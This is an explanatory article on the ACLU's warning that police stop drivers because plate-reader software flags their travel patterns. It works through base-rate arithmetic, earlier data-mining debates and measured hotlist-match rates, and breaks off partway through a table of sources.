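# The ACLU's base-rate argument against AI flags for suspicious driving patterns

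## The ACLU's warning and the systems it describes

On 26 October 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organisation, warned that police are stopping drivers because software has flagged their travel as suspicious. The software searches records from roadside licence-plate cameras and can flag drivers whom nobody previously suspected of anything. Jay Stanley (2026), a senior policy analyst in the ACLU's Speech, Privacy, and Technology Project, gathered cases from several states in *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns*, a post on the ACLU's website. He argued that more innocent people may face such stops as the technology spreads.

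Part of the warning is statistical. Few drivers on any road are trafficking drugs or people, the crimes that police often hope to find this way, so a system that examines every passing car may flag more innocent drivers than guilty ones. This is a base-rate argument. The base rate is the share of a population that has a given trait, here the share of drivers who are committing the crime. When it is very low, innocent drivers far outnumber guilty ones, so a system that flags most of the guilty and only a small share of the innocent can still produce more false positives (innocent drivers flagged) than correct flags. The same reasoning applies to any search for something rare, such as screening healthy people for uncommon diseases.

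The stops are often pretextual, meaning that an officer pulls a driver over for a minor violation, such as drifting out of a lane or failing to signal, in order to investigate something else. The violation may be real, though Stanley, in defining the term, says officers often invent it. He opens with Grace Knowles, whom an officer stopped on a road trip in September 2025, supposedly for staying too long in the left lane. He adds that police have their own names for the practice, including "whisper stops" and "intel stops".

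The pretext makes the statistics hard to check. When an officer writes down only a lane violation and not the flag, ordinary traffic-stop records cannot show how many flagged drivers turned out to be innocent. Jake Laperruque (2026) observes in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* that the true reason for the stops in Stanley's post came out only through drivers' questions and court proceedings.

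### How a plate reader works

A plate reader, or automated licence plate reader (ALPR), is a camera with software that turns images of passing plates into text. The system stores the text with the photograph, place and time, and often a description of the vehicle. Officers can search these records later during an investigation. Flock Safety, based in Atlanta, and Axon are two of the better-known sellers to US police, according to Bruce Gil (2026), in *Police Are Using AI to Pull Over Drivers for ‘Suspicious’ Behavior*.

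The cameras record every passing car, so a camera that captures a stolen car also captures several thousand others that day. Schneier's *Applying AI to License Plate Surveillance* reports that Westchester County, New York, was scanning more than 16 million plates a week with its 480 cameras, a figure revealed by a defence lawyer's public-records request. That is nearly 5,000 readings per camera per day.

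A single reading shows police only that a car was at a particular junction at a particular minute. The value comes from combining readings from many cameras. An earlier ACLU post, Stanley's *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police* (2025), starts from the fact that Flock streams its readings into a private national database that officers around the country can search. With enough cameras, the database holds a partial record of where each vehicle has been. The record has gaps where there are no cameras, and it tracks the car regardless of who is driving.

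The public was already divided over plate readers when the October warning appeared. Gil cites an August 2026 YouGov survey in which 46% of respondents opposed police use of them in their communities and 38% supported it.

### Hotlist alerts and pattern flags

In the older use of plate readers, someone reports a car stolen and police add its plate to a hotlist. When a camera reads a plate, software checks it against the hotlist and sends officers a hotlist alert if it matches. The suspicion comes from the theft report, and the camera only finds the car.

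Software produces a pattern flag by comparing the readings a vehicle has left over some period with a description of suspicious movement, not by checking a list. The description might be a fixed rule, such as the vehicle appearing in more than one state within a month, or a score from a model trained on past cases. If the vehicle fits, police receive a notice about it, though nobody has reported a crime or named the car. People call both versions AI, even though a spreadsheet could apply the fixed rule. The label doesn't affect the base-rate argument, which depends on how often the method flags guilty drivers and how often it flags innocent ones.

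Stanley contrasts investigating suspicious vehicles with generating suspicion "where none previously existed". In August 2026, he had similarly told the Daily Caller News Foundation that a new Flock tool had crossed a line to "deciding who is suspicious", as Dylan Kresak (2026) reported in *This Flock AI Tool Finds You Without A Name Or Plate*. Laperruque calls the result "synthetic suspicion", meaning that AI supplies the justification for a police action. He also applies the term to facial recognition, which blurs the difference between a face match, which identifies someone as the person in a crime scene picture, and a pattern flag, which can have the identity right and still point at someone who has done nothing.

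Hotlist alerts can also be wrong, because the camera may misread a character or the list may be out of date. A September 2026 entry in a list of plate-reader incidents kept by the Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm, describes a driver in DeKalb County, Georgia, whom police pulled over twice after Flock cameras wrongly flagged her new car for insurance violations. Such mistakes can be frightening and even dangerous, but they are factual errors that an officer can often catch before a stop by comparing the plate with the photograph or checking the registration. A pattern flag may involve no factual error, since the car may really have been in three states that month. Short of a longer investigation, an officer can find out whether the trip was criminal only by stopping the driver and asking.

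Stanley calls an officer on the street reacting to something odd "one thing" and treats analyzing everyone's movements as quite another. The base-rate argument partly supports this distinction. An officer's hunches also produce false positives, perhaps at a higher rate than software would. But one officer sees a limited number of cars in a shift and forms hunches about very few of them, while a pattern search can cover every vehicle in the database, so the same error rate affects far more people.

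A search started by an officer falls between the hotlist alert and the automatic flag. Sometimes the officer already has a plate and wants its history, which is ordinary investigation. Sometimes the officer has a crime but no plate, and wants to know, for example, which vehicles were near three burglaries at the right times. And sometimes the officer has neither, and searches for a kind of behaviour that seems worth looking into. Stanley's objection applies to this last kind of search even though a person typed it in. Whether there is a known crime matters more to the statistics than whether the software acts unprompted, because a known crime shrinks the pool of innocent drivers who could match the search.

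Pattern analysis predates Flock's recent products. In the Westchester case, the software examined the driving patterns of anyone who had passed the county's cameras over a two-year period. Two other vendors, Vigilant and Rekor, advertise the same kind of analysis, according to a post on the ACLU of Maine's site. The Associated Press' *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with suspicious travel patterns* revealed in November 2025 that the US Border Patrol runs its own programme, with its own criteria for suspicious driving.

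### What Flock's tools do

Most of the argument has been about Flock, and its Multi-State Insights product first caught Stanley's attention. Flock Safety (2025) announced a new set of AI and data-analysis products for police in a press release on 13 February that year, where Stanley found the feature. Flock Safety's *The Future of Investigations* says that trafficking and organised retail theft often cross state lines, so the feature alerts police "when suspect vehicles have been detected in multiple states". A product notice on Stirm Group's site adds that it looks back over the past 30 days.

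On that description, Multi-State Insights notifies police unprompted. The trigger is less clear because the description does not define "suspect". If the word refers to vehicles that police have already listed, the feature is an elaborate hotlist alert, notifying investigators that a car they were looking for has crossed a border. If appearing in several states is what makes a vehicle suspect, the feature is a pattern flag, and lorry drivers and people who live near a state line would trigger it every month. Stanley read it the second way, although he wrote that the company was "apparently" analysing driving patterns. Flock describes its analysis of hotlist matches under a separate name, Hotlist Hotspot Insights, which slightly supports his reading but does not settle the question.

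Plate Swap Insights, another feature from the same launch, identifies plates that cameras have seen on more than one vehicle in the past 30 days. It also flags a pattern, and the driver need not be on any list. But this pattern has few innocent explanations, such as a camera misreading a character or an owner moving a plate to a new car, whereas interstate travel is lawful and common. Two pattern flags from one vendor can therefore differ enormously in how many innocent people they catch because of the behaviour each one detects, not the quality of the software.

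Flock also sells tools for finding vehicles that travel together. Stanley's July post lists a "Linked Vehicles" or "Convoy Search", which is described as revealing vehicles that cameras frequently record together, and a "Multiple locations search" for vehicles that turn up at several places. He found both in a larger product, Investigations Manager, which Flock Safety (2025) had described that January as a toolset for retailers' loss-prevention teams. Their names and descriptions suggest that an officer runs a search and the system returns a list. In his October post, Stanley described the capability as tracking people's associations.

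The number of chance results such a search returns depends on where it starts. An officer who enters one plate compares that vehicle with all the others. A search for any two vehicles that often appear together compares every possible pair, and 1,000 vehicles make 499,500 pairs. Many of these pairs will belong to neighbours, colleagues on the same shift or strangers with the same commute.

In August 2025 Flock added Flock Intelligence, a search tool that takes questions in ordinary language. It too runs only when a user enters a question. Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025) reported that the tool brings up a few dozen relevant images within seconds.

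Flock's most capable product is OS Investigate, first called Nightshift. WIRED described it in August 2026, after its reporters Dhruv Mehrotra and Dell Cameron reconstructed the tool from files exposed through Flock's login pages. *Flock’s new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) summarises their findings. The tool can connect plate readings with police case files, arrest records, emergency-call logs, ballistics results and commercial identity databases. Of the ready-made prompts WIRED examined, 19 concern patterns, and 14 need no plate, name or physical description. The officer enters a place, a period and a behaviour, and the tool returns the people or vehicles that match.

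Some of the prompts are close to routine detective work. One searches for likely witnesses by finding the vehicles that cameras recorded most often in a neighbourhood over the past 14 days. Another finds vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days, which would fit a thief targeting a retail chain but also much of the public running errands. A third starts with people who have had more than two arrests in two years, maps their homes and requests a detailed "workup" on three of them. The tool can link a plate to names, addresses, relatives and phone numbers. Kresak reports that it also ranks a driver's "associates" by how often their vehicles appear at the same camera. Constantin cautions that such a link does not mean the owners know each other.

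OS Investigate responds to an officer's query and does not flag drivers unprompted, at least in the workflows WIRED reconstructed. That makes it milder than a system that does, but it still crosses Stanley's line because an officer can start with no crime and finish with a list of names. The reporters saw the prompts and forms but not the model's underlying instructions or the checks that run on Flock's servers, so the files do not show which requests the finished product would refuse. A prompt in the code also does not prove that any officer has used it. Flock says it is still testing the tool, while Stanley writes that some police already use it. Both could be true if police departments are the testers.

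None of this connects a particular Flock product to the stop that opens Stanley's post. TechSpot's *Police are pulling people over because license plate cameras say their travel* points out that Knowles's account did not mention Flock, but says Flock or a similar company was the likely source of the data.

### From a question to a warning

Stanley based his July 2025 post on Flock's marketing material and had no stops to report. Much of his case was about principle. He argued that police should not store records of everyone's travel, let alone run them through algorithms. He also warned that software trained on past criminal records might treat people as suspicious for living in a neighbourhood that police had watched more closely. Because Flock is a private company, outside open-records laws, he wrote, the public knew nothing of the algorithm's logic, its training data or "the frequency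 and nature of its error rates". He then asked whether anyone knows of movement patterns characteristic of crime that "won't sweep in vastly larger numbers of innocent people".

That question is separate from the ACLU's other objections. Flock could publish its algorithm and remove all bias, and most of the drivers it flags might still be innocent. A reader who thinks that police should hold no travel records at all does not need the statistics to object to the flags. Better cameras and larger models help only if guilty drivers move differently from innocent ones in a way that a camera can record, and a courier with drugs in the boot may leave exactly the same readings as a salesman visiting a customer.

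Taken literally, the question can probably be answered with patterns that have few innocent explanations, though Stanley would not welcome that answer. Examples are a plate that appears on two cars and a car that was near five burglaries at the time of each. Such patterns are narrow and closely tied to a particular offence. His doubt is much more convincing when applied to broad patterns, such as travel through several states, which is what Multi-State Insights searches for, as he read it.

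By October 2026 the question had become a prediction. Tom's Hardware's *Police reportedly pulling motorists over because AI algorithms deem their driving patterns* summarised the ACLU as warning that AI surveillance systems will "sweep in more innocent people than wrongdoers". This claim is more definite than the previous year's "vastly larger numbers", though the ratio is more modest. It implies that precision, the share of flagged drivers who are guilty, is below one half. That would not make the flags worthless, because a flagged driver could be fifty times as likely as the average driver to be trafficking drugs and still probably be innocent.

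Evidence that police act on travel patterns emerged between the two posts, including the reporting on the Border Patrol, WIRED's account of OS Investigate and a series of individual stops. It shows the practice in use, whereas in 2025 the practice was a line in a press release. It gives much less support to the statistical claim. Stanley relies on "stories from across the country" to say that the approach is spreading, and stories can show that such stops happen, but not how many there are or what proportion find anything. Laperruque is more guarded and writes that stops of this type appear to be happening more often.

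Amanda Greenwood (2026), in a Newsweek article covering the October post, *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law*, attributes two numbers to the ACLU: there are around 120,000 Flock cameras, and less than 1% of the vehicles that plate readers scan are associated with crime or any wrongdoing. The second is the closest thing to a base rate in the debate, but not quite the one the argument requires. It covers all wrongdoing, while a pattern flag for trafficking is meant to detect only one kind, which must be rarer. And if the figure comes from hotlist matches, it leaves out traffickers whose cars are on no list, the drivers a pattern flag is supposed to find. Greenwood gives neither a false-positive rate (the share of innocent drivers a system flags) nor a sensitivity (the share of guilty drivers it flags). The balance of innocent and guilty among flagged drivers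 depends on both, as well as on the base rate.

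## The arithmetic: when most flagged drivers are innocent

The probability that a flagged driver is guilty is the system's precision. It depends on the base rate as well as on the system's sensitivity and false-positive rate, and when the base rate is low, it can be far below the sensitivity. For example, a system that catches nine in ten drug couriers may be wrong about eleven of every twelve drivers it flags.

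### Bayes' rule and an invented example

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, connects these quantities. Precision is the probability that a driver is guilty, given a flag. By definition, that is the probability of being both guilty and flagged, divided by the probability of being flagged at all. The chance of being guilty and flagged is the base rate times the sensitivity. Innocent drivers draw flags too, and the chance of being innocent and flagged is one minus the base rate, times the false-positive rate. Adding the two gives the overall chance of a flag, so:

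precision = (base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

Suppose a region has 1,000,000 drivers, of whom 1 in 1,000 is carrying drugs to sell. That makes 1,000 couriers and 999,000 innocent drivers. If the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, it flags 900 couriers and 9,990 innocent drivers. Police receive 10,890 flags, of which 900 are right, a precision of about 8%. These inputs are invented to show the mechanism and don't describe a real product.

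The software in this example works well. An officer who stopped cars at random would find a courier once in 1,000 stops, while one who followed the flags would find one in about twelve. Most of the flags are still wrong because innocent drivers so outnumber couriers that the 1% of them flagged by mistake is a larger group than the 90% of couriers flagged correctly.

A single accuracy figure hides this. The invented system classifies 989,910 of the 1,000,000 drivers correctly, so it is 99% accurate. A system that never flagged anyone would be useless, yet it would be 99.9% accurate because it would be wrong only about the 1,000 couriers.

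The rule is shorter when stated in odds. Before any flag, the odds that a driver is a courier are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. Here the ratio is 90, so the odds after a flag are 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11. The ratio would have to be 999 for a flagged driver to have even odds of being a courier.

For most flags to be right, the software would have to flag fewer than 900 of the 999,000 innocent drivers, a false-positive rate below about 0.09%, or one in 1,110. That is about one-eleventh of the hypothetical system's rate. Catching every courier would raise precision only from 8% to 9%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 15%.

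The ACLU's prediction implies that most flags will be wrong. The region has only 1,000 couriers, so this must be true of any system that flags more than 1,000 innocent drivers there, however good it is at spotting couriers. As a rule of thumb for rare crimes, most flags will be wrong unless the share of innocent drivers flagged is smaller than the share of drivers who commit the crime. A system that meets this condition may have a precision above or below one half, depending on its sensitivity.

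So the prediction depends on two factual premises as well as Bayes' rule. The crime must be rare among the drivers scanned, and the software must flag innocent drivers at a higher rate than the crime occurs among those scanned. The first premise is easy to believe for trafficking. The second is plausible when the software flags interstate travel, but much less plausible when it flags a plate that appears on two different cars.

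### Which crime, which drivers, what period

The base rate matters as much as the quality of the software. The table keeps the invented system's 90% sensitivity and 1% false-positive rate and changes only the share of the 1,000,000 drivers who are guilty.

| Base rate | Guilty drivers flagged | Innocent drivers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | about 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | about 8% |
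| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | about 48% |
| 5 in 100 | 45,000 | 9,500 | about 83% |

Most flagged drivers are innocent when the base rate is below about 1.1%, or one driver in 91. The ACLU's figure of "less than 1%" of scanned vehicles, which Greenwood reported, is therefore compatible with a precision anywhere from just under one half to close to zero.

Police records don't show the true base rate, because officers learn what is in a car only when they search it. The University of Michigan's *Study*, an article about research on racial bias in police searches, notes that researchers do not know whether unsearched drivers had contraband. An ACLU post on traffic enforcement comes closer to a usable number. It cites studies from around the country in which police arrested drivers for contraband in under 1% of traffic stops, and in some places in as few as 0.3%. That share of stops can be lower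 than the base rate among all drivers, because officers don't search everyone they stop and so miss some contraband. It can also be higher, because officers choose whom to stop, and if they choose with any skill, the drivers they stop are guilty more often than the drivers they let pass.

The result also depends on which crimes count as a success. Far more people carry a little cannabis in the car than transport kilograms of it, so a police department that counts both will report a better result. Suppose officers in the invented region stop and search everyone the software flags, and 5% of the 9,990 drivers who are not couriers have a small amount of some illegal drug. Officers would then find drugs on about 1,400 of the 10,890 drivers, and the hit rate, meaning the share of stops that find evidence of a crime, would rise from 8% to 13%. If possession has no connection with the travel pattern,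 as in this example, the software contributed nothing to the extra finds, because random searches would have found small amounts just as often.

A false-positive rate is also an average across drivers, so it can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose the overall rate is 1%, and 20,000 of the million drivers are long-haul lorry drivers. If half of the false flags fall on them, the software flags about a quarter of innocent lorry drivers and only about 0.5% of other innocent drivers. A department could truthfully report the 1% rate, but it would greatly understate how often innocent lorry drivers are flagged.

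The period is the easiest of these to overlook. A false-positive rate of 1% means little unless it is stated per reading, per day or per driver per year. The Westchester system Schneier described took in more than 16 million readings a week, so software that judged each reading separately and wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce some 160,000 false flags weekly. Software that judged each vehicle once, on its whole record, would produce far fewer. Repeated checks can also raise the total. If the invented system examined every driver daily for 30 days, and its errors fell on different people at random each day, it would flag about 260,000 innocent drivers at least once. If it flagged the same unusual commuters every day, the total would stay at 9,990. The real total would probably fall somewhere between, since unusual routines tend to persist but sometimes change, for example during holidays.

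Pattern flags are based on days or weeks of driving, while a search shows only what is in the car now. A courier who delivered his load yesterday and is driving home empty will look innocent, and police will count a correct flag as a failed stop. A low hit rate therefore doesn't prove that precision is equally low, but a department that makes this excuse would need some evidence that the drivers it found with nothing illegal were couriers.

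### Earlier uses of the argument

Computer security researchers have worked through the same problem with intrusion detection systems, which read a network's activity logs and raise an alarm when something resembles an attack. In 2000, Axelsson asked in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* how good such a system would have to be. His example was a small installation with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and two attacks, each affecting ten records. The base rate is then 20 records in a million, or 2 in 100,000.

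With perfect sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of the alarms in this installation would be genuine. With a more realistic sensitivity of 70%, the share would fall only to 58%. But if the false-positive rate rose to 1 in 1,000, the administrator would get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so only around 2% of alarms would be genuine. Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks.

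He then compared this requirement with published tests of real detectors. Signature detectors looked for known attacks described in advance, while anomaly detectors looked for anything unusual for that user or machine. The anomaly detectors produced false alarms at least ten times too often for his scenario, and with some systems only one alarm in 1,000 would have been right. The best signature detectors came close to what he required. Among Flock's products, Plate Swap Insights resembles a signature detector, since it looks for one specific thing that thieves do. A search for "unusual" travel is an anomaly detector, and if the comparison holds, it should do much worse.

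Axelsson also warned about how researchers measure false-positive rates. In the largest of the tests, which the US defence research agency DARPA had commissioned, the kinds of attack changed but the background traffic stayed much the same. He suspected that this made the detectors look better than they were, because nobody had tested them on activity that was new but harmless. Such activity is common on roads. A vendor that measured false positives on a city's weekday commuters would learn little about the rate in Thanksgiving week, when millions of Americans make long journeys they don't usually make.

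Axelsson's prediction that the problem would get worse as faster computers produced more log data without a matching rise in attacks applies less well to drivers. More cameras also produce more readings without producing more couriers, but if software judges drivers by their whole record, the extra readings add no innocent drivers to the pool and may help distinguish a courier from a salesman. Axelsson also acknowledged that he had assumed his base rates, not measured them, and he closed by saying that proving detectors could never meet his standard would take as much work as proving that they could.

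The argument was extended from computers to people after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when US agencies took an interest in searching large databases for signs of terrorism. Jonas and Harper (2006) argued that this would fail in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute. Jeff Jonas was a data scientist at IBM, and Jim Harper directed Cato's work on information policy. They distinguished subject-based analysis, which starts from a known suspect and follows that person's connections, from pattern-based analysis, which searches everybody's data for behaviour that might predict a crime. They did not object to subject-based analysis and thought it could have led investigators to several of the hijackers. Stanley later drew a similar distinction between investigating suspicion and generating it.

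Jonas and Harper argued that pattern-based searches would not find terrorists. Attacks were too few and too different from one another for analysts to learn a pattern, and even a good pattern would send investigators after huge numbers of innocent people. To illustrate the second problem, they imagined a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 Americans and a test that is right 99% of the time. Testing all 300 million people would find 297,000 of the 300,000 patients, but it would also send nearly three million healthy people for a needless biopsy.

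The lack of patterns is a weaker objection to looking for drug couriers than to looking for terrorists. Police seize drugs from cars often enough to give software plenty of examples, though these come only from drivers whom police chose to stop, so a model trained on them may learn the officers' habits as well as the couriers'. The base rates differ even more. The 19 hijackers amounted to about one for every 16 million Americans, and traffickers are much more common, so a system that would be useless for finding terrorists could still be of some use against trafficking.

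Jonas and Harper's most vivid evidence comes from a program that Hank Asher, who owned the data company Seisint, wrote shortly after the September 11 attacks. It searched for people with possible links to terrorism, using ethnicity and religion among its criteria, and eventually produced 1,200 names, five of which belonged to hijackers. Jonas and Harper call this a false-positive rate of more than 99%, but that figure is the share of the names that were wrong. The term usually means the share of innocent people who are flagged, which in this case was about four in a million. The paper switches between these two meanings more than once, which makes its figures hard to compare.

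Asher's list supports the base-rate argument better than its critics did. A name on the list was about 66,000 times as likely to be a hijacker's as a name picked at random from the population, yet 239 out of every 240 names on it did not belong to hijackers. As Jonas and Harper rightly stress, Asher achieved even this with hindsight, since he was searching after the attack, when investigators already knew a good deal about who had carried it out.

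Harper (2007) repeated the case before the Senate Judiciary Committee in January 2007. He warned that false positives would expose law-abiding Americans to investigation for "entirely lawful and innocent behavior", and he included travel among the data such searches would use. At the same hearing Kim Taipale, who ran a research centre on technology and security policy, accused the Cato paper's authors of neglecting base rates themselves (Taipale, 2007, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*).

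Jonas and Harper had observed that even well-targeted junk mail gets a response from only a few per cent of recipients, and they took this as a sign of how poorly prediction works. Taipale replied that a 5% response is a failure or a success depending on the response rate the firm would have got by writing to everyone. If that rate was 2.5%, targeting had halved the cost of finding each customer. He called the improvement "lift" and argued that any appreciable lift helps an agency use its limited staff better.

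He was right about the arithmetic. The invented plate-reader system has an enormous lift, more than 80, and a precision of 8%. Lift measures what the agency gains from following flags compared with searching at random. It doesn't measure what happens to the 92% of flagged drivers who are innocent. An agency also seldom has to choose between following flags and stopping cars at random, because it can leave most cars alone. Two people can agree on every number in the example and still disagree about the system, one favoring it because the flags do far better than chance and the other opposing it because most flagged drivers have done nothing wrong.

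The Institute for Justice used a related calculation in July 2026. Flock says that its cameras read 93 of every 100 plates correctly and take more than 20 billion readings a month, which implies well over a billion misreadings a month. The calculation shows how a small error rate produces many errors at high volume, but it doesn't measure precision, because most misread plates match nothing on a hotlist and trigger no alert. *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions*, by Maria Lungo and Steven Johnson of the University of Virginia, focuses on the threshold at which a system raises an alert. It begins with Taki Allen, a 17-year-old in Baltimore. In October 2025, a school security camera with AI software mistook the bag of crisps in his pocket for a gun.

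### Flagging only the highest scores

Many systems give each driver a score rather than a yes or no, and the user sets the score that triggers a flag. One answer to the base-rate argument is to raise that threshold. Taipale made this point against the Cato paper when he distinguished ranking people from sorting them into two groups. But a higher threshold lets real threats through, while a lower one brings more mistaken identifications, as Lungo and Johnson write in the version of their article published by Techdirt (2026).

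How many more couriers a higher threshold would miss depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose, generously, that couriers' scores and innocent drivers' scores follow bell curves of the same width, with the couriers' curve further to the right. If one threshold gives the invented system's 90% sensitivity and 1% false-positive rate, then raising it until half the flags are right lowers sensitivity to about 65%. Police would miss roughly 250 of the 900 couriers they had been catching, but they would stop flagging more than 9,000 innocent drivers. Most people would accept that trade, and if real scores behaved like this, the base-rate argument would be much weaker.

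They may not behave like this, because some innocent drivers do exactly what couriers do. Suppose 5,000 of the innocent drivers are salesmen, delivery drivers and people visiting distant family, and their plate readings look the same as those of the 1,000 couriers. The software then scores both groups alike, so any threshold flags the same proportion of each. It flags at least five innocent drivers for every courier, and precision cannot exceed about 17%.

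This is why the question Stanley asked in July 2025 about movement patterns characteristic of crime matters. The answer depends on traffic rather than software, specifically on how many innocent drivers have records like those of the guilty. A vendor could investigate this by scoring a large sample of ordinary drivers and examining those with the highest scores.

Combining several kinds of evidence may work where raising the threshold does not. Taipale proposed separately modeling the lesser activities that precede an attack, such as identity theft or moving money, and then combining the results. By Bayes' rule, three independent signs, each ten times as common among couriers as among innocent drivers, multiply the odds that a driver is a courier by 1,000. This raises a probability of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2.

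The figures for several signs can be multiplied together only if the signs are independent. Driving a long way, stopping briefly and returning overnight might each be ten times as common among couriers as among other drivers. But a man who delivers car parts does all three because of his job, so after the first sign, the other two add almost no evidence that he is a courier. Multiplying the three figures would greatly overstate the probability that he is one. Evidence from outside the plate data, such as an informant's tip about a particular car, is much more likely to add new information.

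### Watching only certain roads

Police could also raise the base rate by looking where the crime is more common. A change from 1 courier in 1,000 drivers to 1 in 100 would raise the invented system's precision from 8% to 48% with no improvement in the software. Jonas and Harper allowed for this, calling the results of pattern searches essentially useless unless investigators could first narrow the data to sets known to have a high incidence of what they were looking for. The Border Patrol programme, whose cameras the Associated Press found along highways, at least starts from a plausible idea of where smugglers drive.

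The improvement is smaller than it looks if the software already uses the road as evidence. Suppose it treats travel near the border as suspicious. That separates some drivers from others across the whole state, but everyone on a border highway has travelled near the border, so the sign is worthless there and the false-positive rate goes up. If it rose from 1% to 5% on a road where 1 driver in 100 was a courier, precision would be about 15%, not 48%. An analyst may count the road in the base rate or in the score, but not in both, because that would use the same fact twice.

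Police also need evidence that drivers on the road are more likely to carry drugs than drivers elsewhere. Seizure counts alone are not enough, because a road where officers search more cars will yield more drugs even if its drivers are no different. Searching a random sample of drivers would answer the question, but it would also be the kind of intrusion the critics object to. Recording the number of searches per seizure would be an easier first step, though officers' choices about whom to search would still distort the comparison.

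Couriers may then change roads. Jonas and Harper argued that terrorists could defeat a search for unusual behaviour by acting as normally as possible. Taipale answered that avoiding detection takes effort and leaves traces of its own. He said that British forces in Northern Ireland would watch the side roads near a roadblock for drivers trying to avoid it. If that worked, it was because soldiers could see a car turn away from a checkpoint directly ahead. A plate database shows only that a car took the side road. Local people take side roads every day, and navigation apps route other drivers onto them to avoid queues on the motorway.

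### Having an officer check each flag

An officer could look into a flag before stopping the car. Suppose this check leaves the flag on 90% of the guilty drivers and 10% of the innocent ones. In the invented region, 810 of the 900 flagged couriers and 999 of the 9,990 flagged innocent drivers would remain, raising precision from 8% to about 45%. A second check of the same quality would leave 729 couriers and about 100 innocent drivers, for a precision of 88%. Taipale had this in mind when he criticised people who judge a system by a single pass through the data, and it is the most serious reply to the base-rate argument.

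The calculation assumes that the officer's mistakes are independent of the software's. But an officer who opens a flag and sees a map of a long, fast trip through three states is looking at the same facts that produced the flag, and he may well find them suspicious for the same reason. His review helps to the extent that he has information the software lacks. If he approved half of the flags on innocent drivers instead of a tenth, precision would be about 14%, and if he approved every flag, it would stay at 8%.

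Experience with another system gives some reason for doubt. Laperruque describes ELITE, a tool that Palantir developed for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. It scores how confident the agency can be that a target for deportation is at a given address. An officer testified in an Oregon case that he had used it to help choose the site of a raid and did not know what data lay behind its recommendations, so he could not check that data independently. One officer's testimony about immigration raids does not establish how police treat plate-reader flags, but it does show that a human decision does not guarantee an independent check of the evidence.

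Frequent false alarms may also change how people respond to alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, so he turned to studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships. These suggested that most operators would lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings were false. He feared that a network administrator would come to ignore the alarms. A police officer, however, may keep acting on flags long after noticing that they are usually wrong, because a fruitless stop mostly burdens the driver, while a false alarm wastes the administrator's own time.

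Checks such as looking at the registration, reading a case file or asking whether the owner's job explains the trip can prevent stops because they happen before anyone meets the driver. If the check consists of pulling the car over and asking where it has been, all 9,990 innocent drivers still get stopped. The second stage may then spare most of them a search, which has some value, but it doesn't answer a complaint about stops.

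### Accepting false alarms, as medicine does

Doctors use tests with low precision. Axelsson introduces his own argument with a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Yet a health service might sensibly use such a test if the disease was deadly, the treatment worked and a second test was cheap and harmless. On this view, the ACLU's arithmetic is correct but proves very little, because precision below one half is not in itself a reason to reject a system.

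With 11 innocent drivers flagged for every courier, most flags are wrong, but one half matters only as the point where "most" begins. Reasonable suspicion, the legal standard for a brief stop, does not require guilt to be more likely than innocence. At this ratio, acting on the flags is worthwhile if stopping one courier does more than 11 times as much good as stopping one innocent driver does harm. People who think of a stop as a five-minute delay will find that condition easy to satisfy, but those who think of a search on the hard shoulder, with a dog and an armed officer, will not, and the base rate doesn't show which of them is right.

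The medical comparison also shows that a defensible programme would need the consent of the people it screens and some benefit to them. Patients usually agree to screening, and an early diagnosis may save their lives, whereas an innocent driver cannot refuse an investigation and gains nothing personally from it. Jonas and Harper also pointed out that following up false leads takes investigators away from real ones. In their view, the millions of needless biopsies would have been a reason not to give everyone their imaginary test, even though it found nearly all the patients.

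Taipale was confident in the technology, but he wanted it used only to investigate activities, such as terrorism, where a political consensus supported aggressive prevention. He also wanted a match to lead to further screening and never to trigger serious consequences automatically. A system that sends officers after possible drug couriers meets those conditions only if they are read loosely, and one that turns flags straight into searches does not meet them at all.

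Medicine has another advantage: doctors find out when a test was wrong. A laboratory examines each biopsy, so they can calculate the test's precision and stop using it if the precision is too low. In written answers to the Senate committee a week after the 2007 hearing, Harper said that secrecy made it difficult to establish which government programmes used data mining, let alone whether it worked. Police departments could avoid that difficulty with plate readers by recording every flag, every stop that followed and what officers found. They could then replace the invented figures of 8% and 45% with measured ones.

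## What counts from working plate readers show

Nearly all the measurements in this debate concern hotlists. Researchers, auditors and police departments have counted how often scanned plates match a list and, in a few places, how often the match was a mistake. These counts provide only indirect evidence about pattern flags, and people often cite them for things they do not measure.

### Where "less than 1%" comes from

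Greenwood gives no source for the ACLU's claim that less than 1% of scanned vehicles have any link to crime or wrongdoing. The ACLU's campaign page *Fight Creepy ALPR Cameras* also lists a version of the claim among its "fast facts". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, has published detailed data that would support the claim, though the ACLU may have used another source.

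For *Data Driven 2*, published by EFF in April 2021, EFF and students at the University of Nevada, Reno, sent more than 100 public-records requests to Californian police agencies. They asked how many plates each agency had scanned in 2018 and 2019, and how many of those scans had matched a hotlist. The dataset covers 89 agencies, 63 of which supplied complete figures for both years. Together, those 63 averaged 840 million scans a year, of which 0.05% (1 in 2,000) matched a hotlist.

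Other counts give different shares. Maass and Lipton gathered records from agencies around the country for EFF's previous survey. *Eyes on the Road* (Stolmack, 2025) cites a 2020 California State Auditor report on the images that Los Angeles stores. The ACLU of Maryland published figures for the state.

| Source | Scans counted | Share matching a list |
|---|---|---|
| ACLU of Maryland | 29 million, January to May 2012 | 0.2% |
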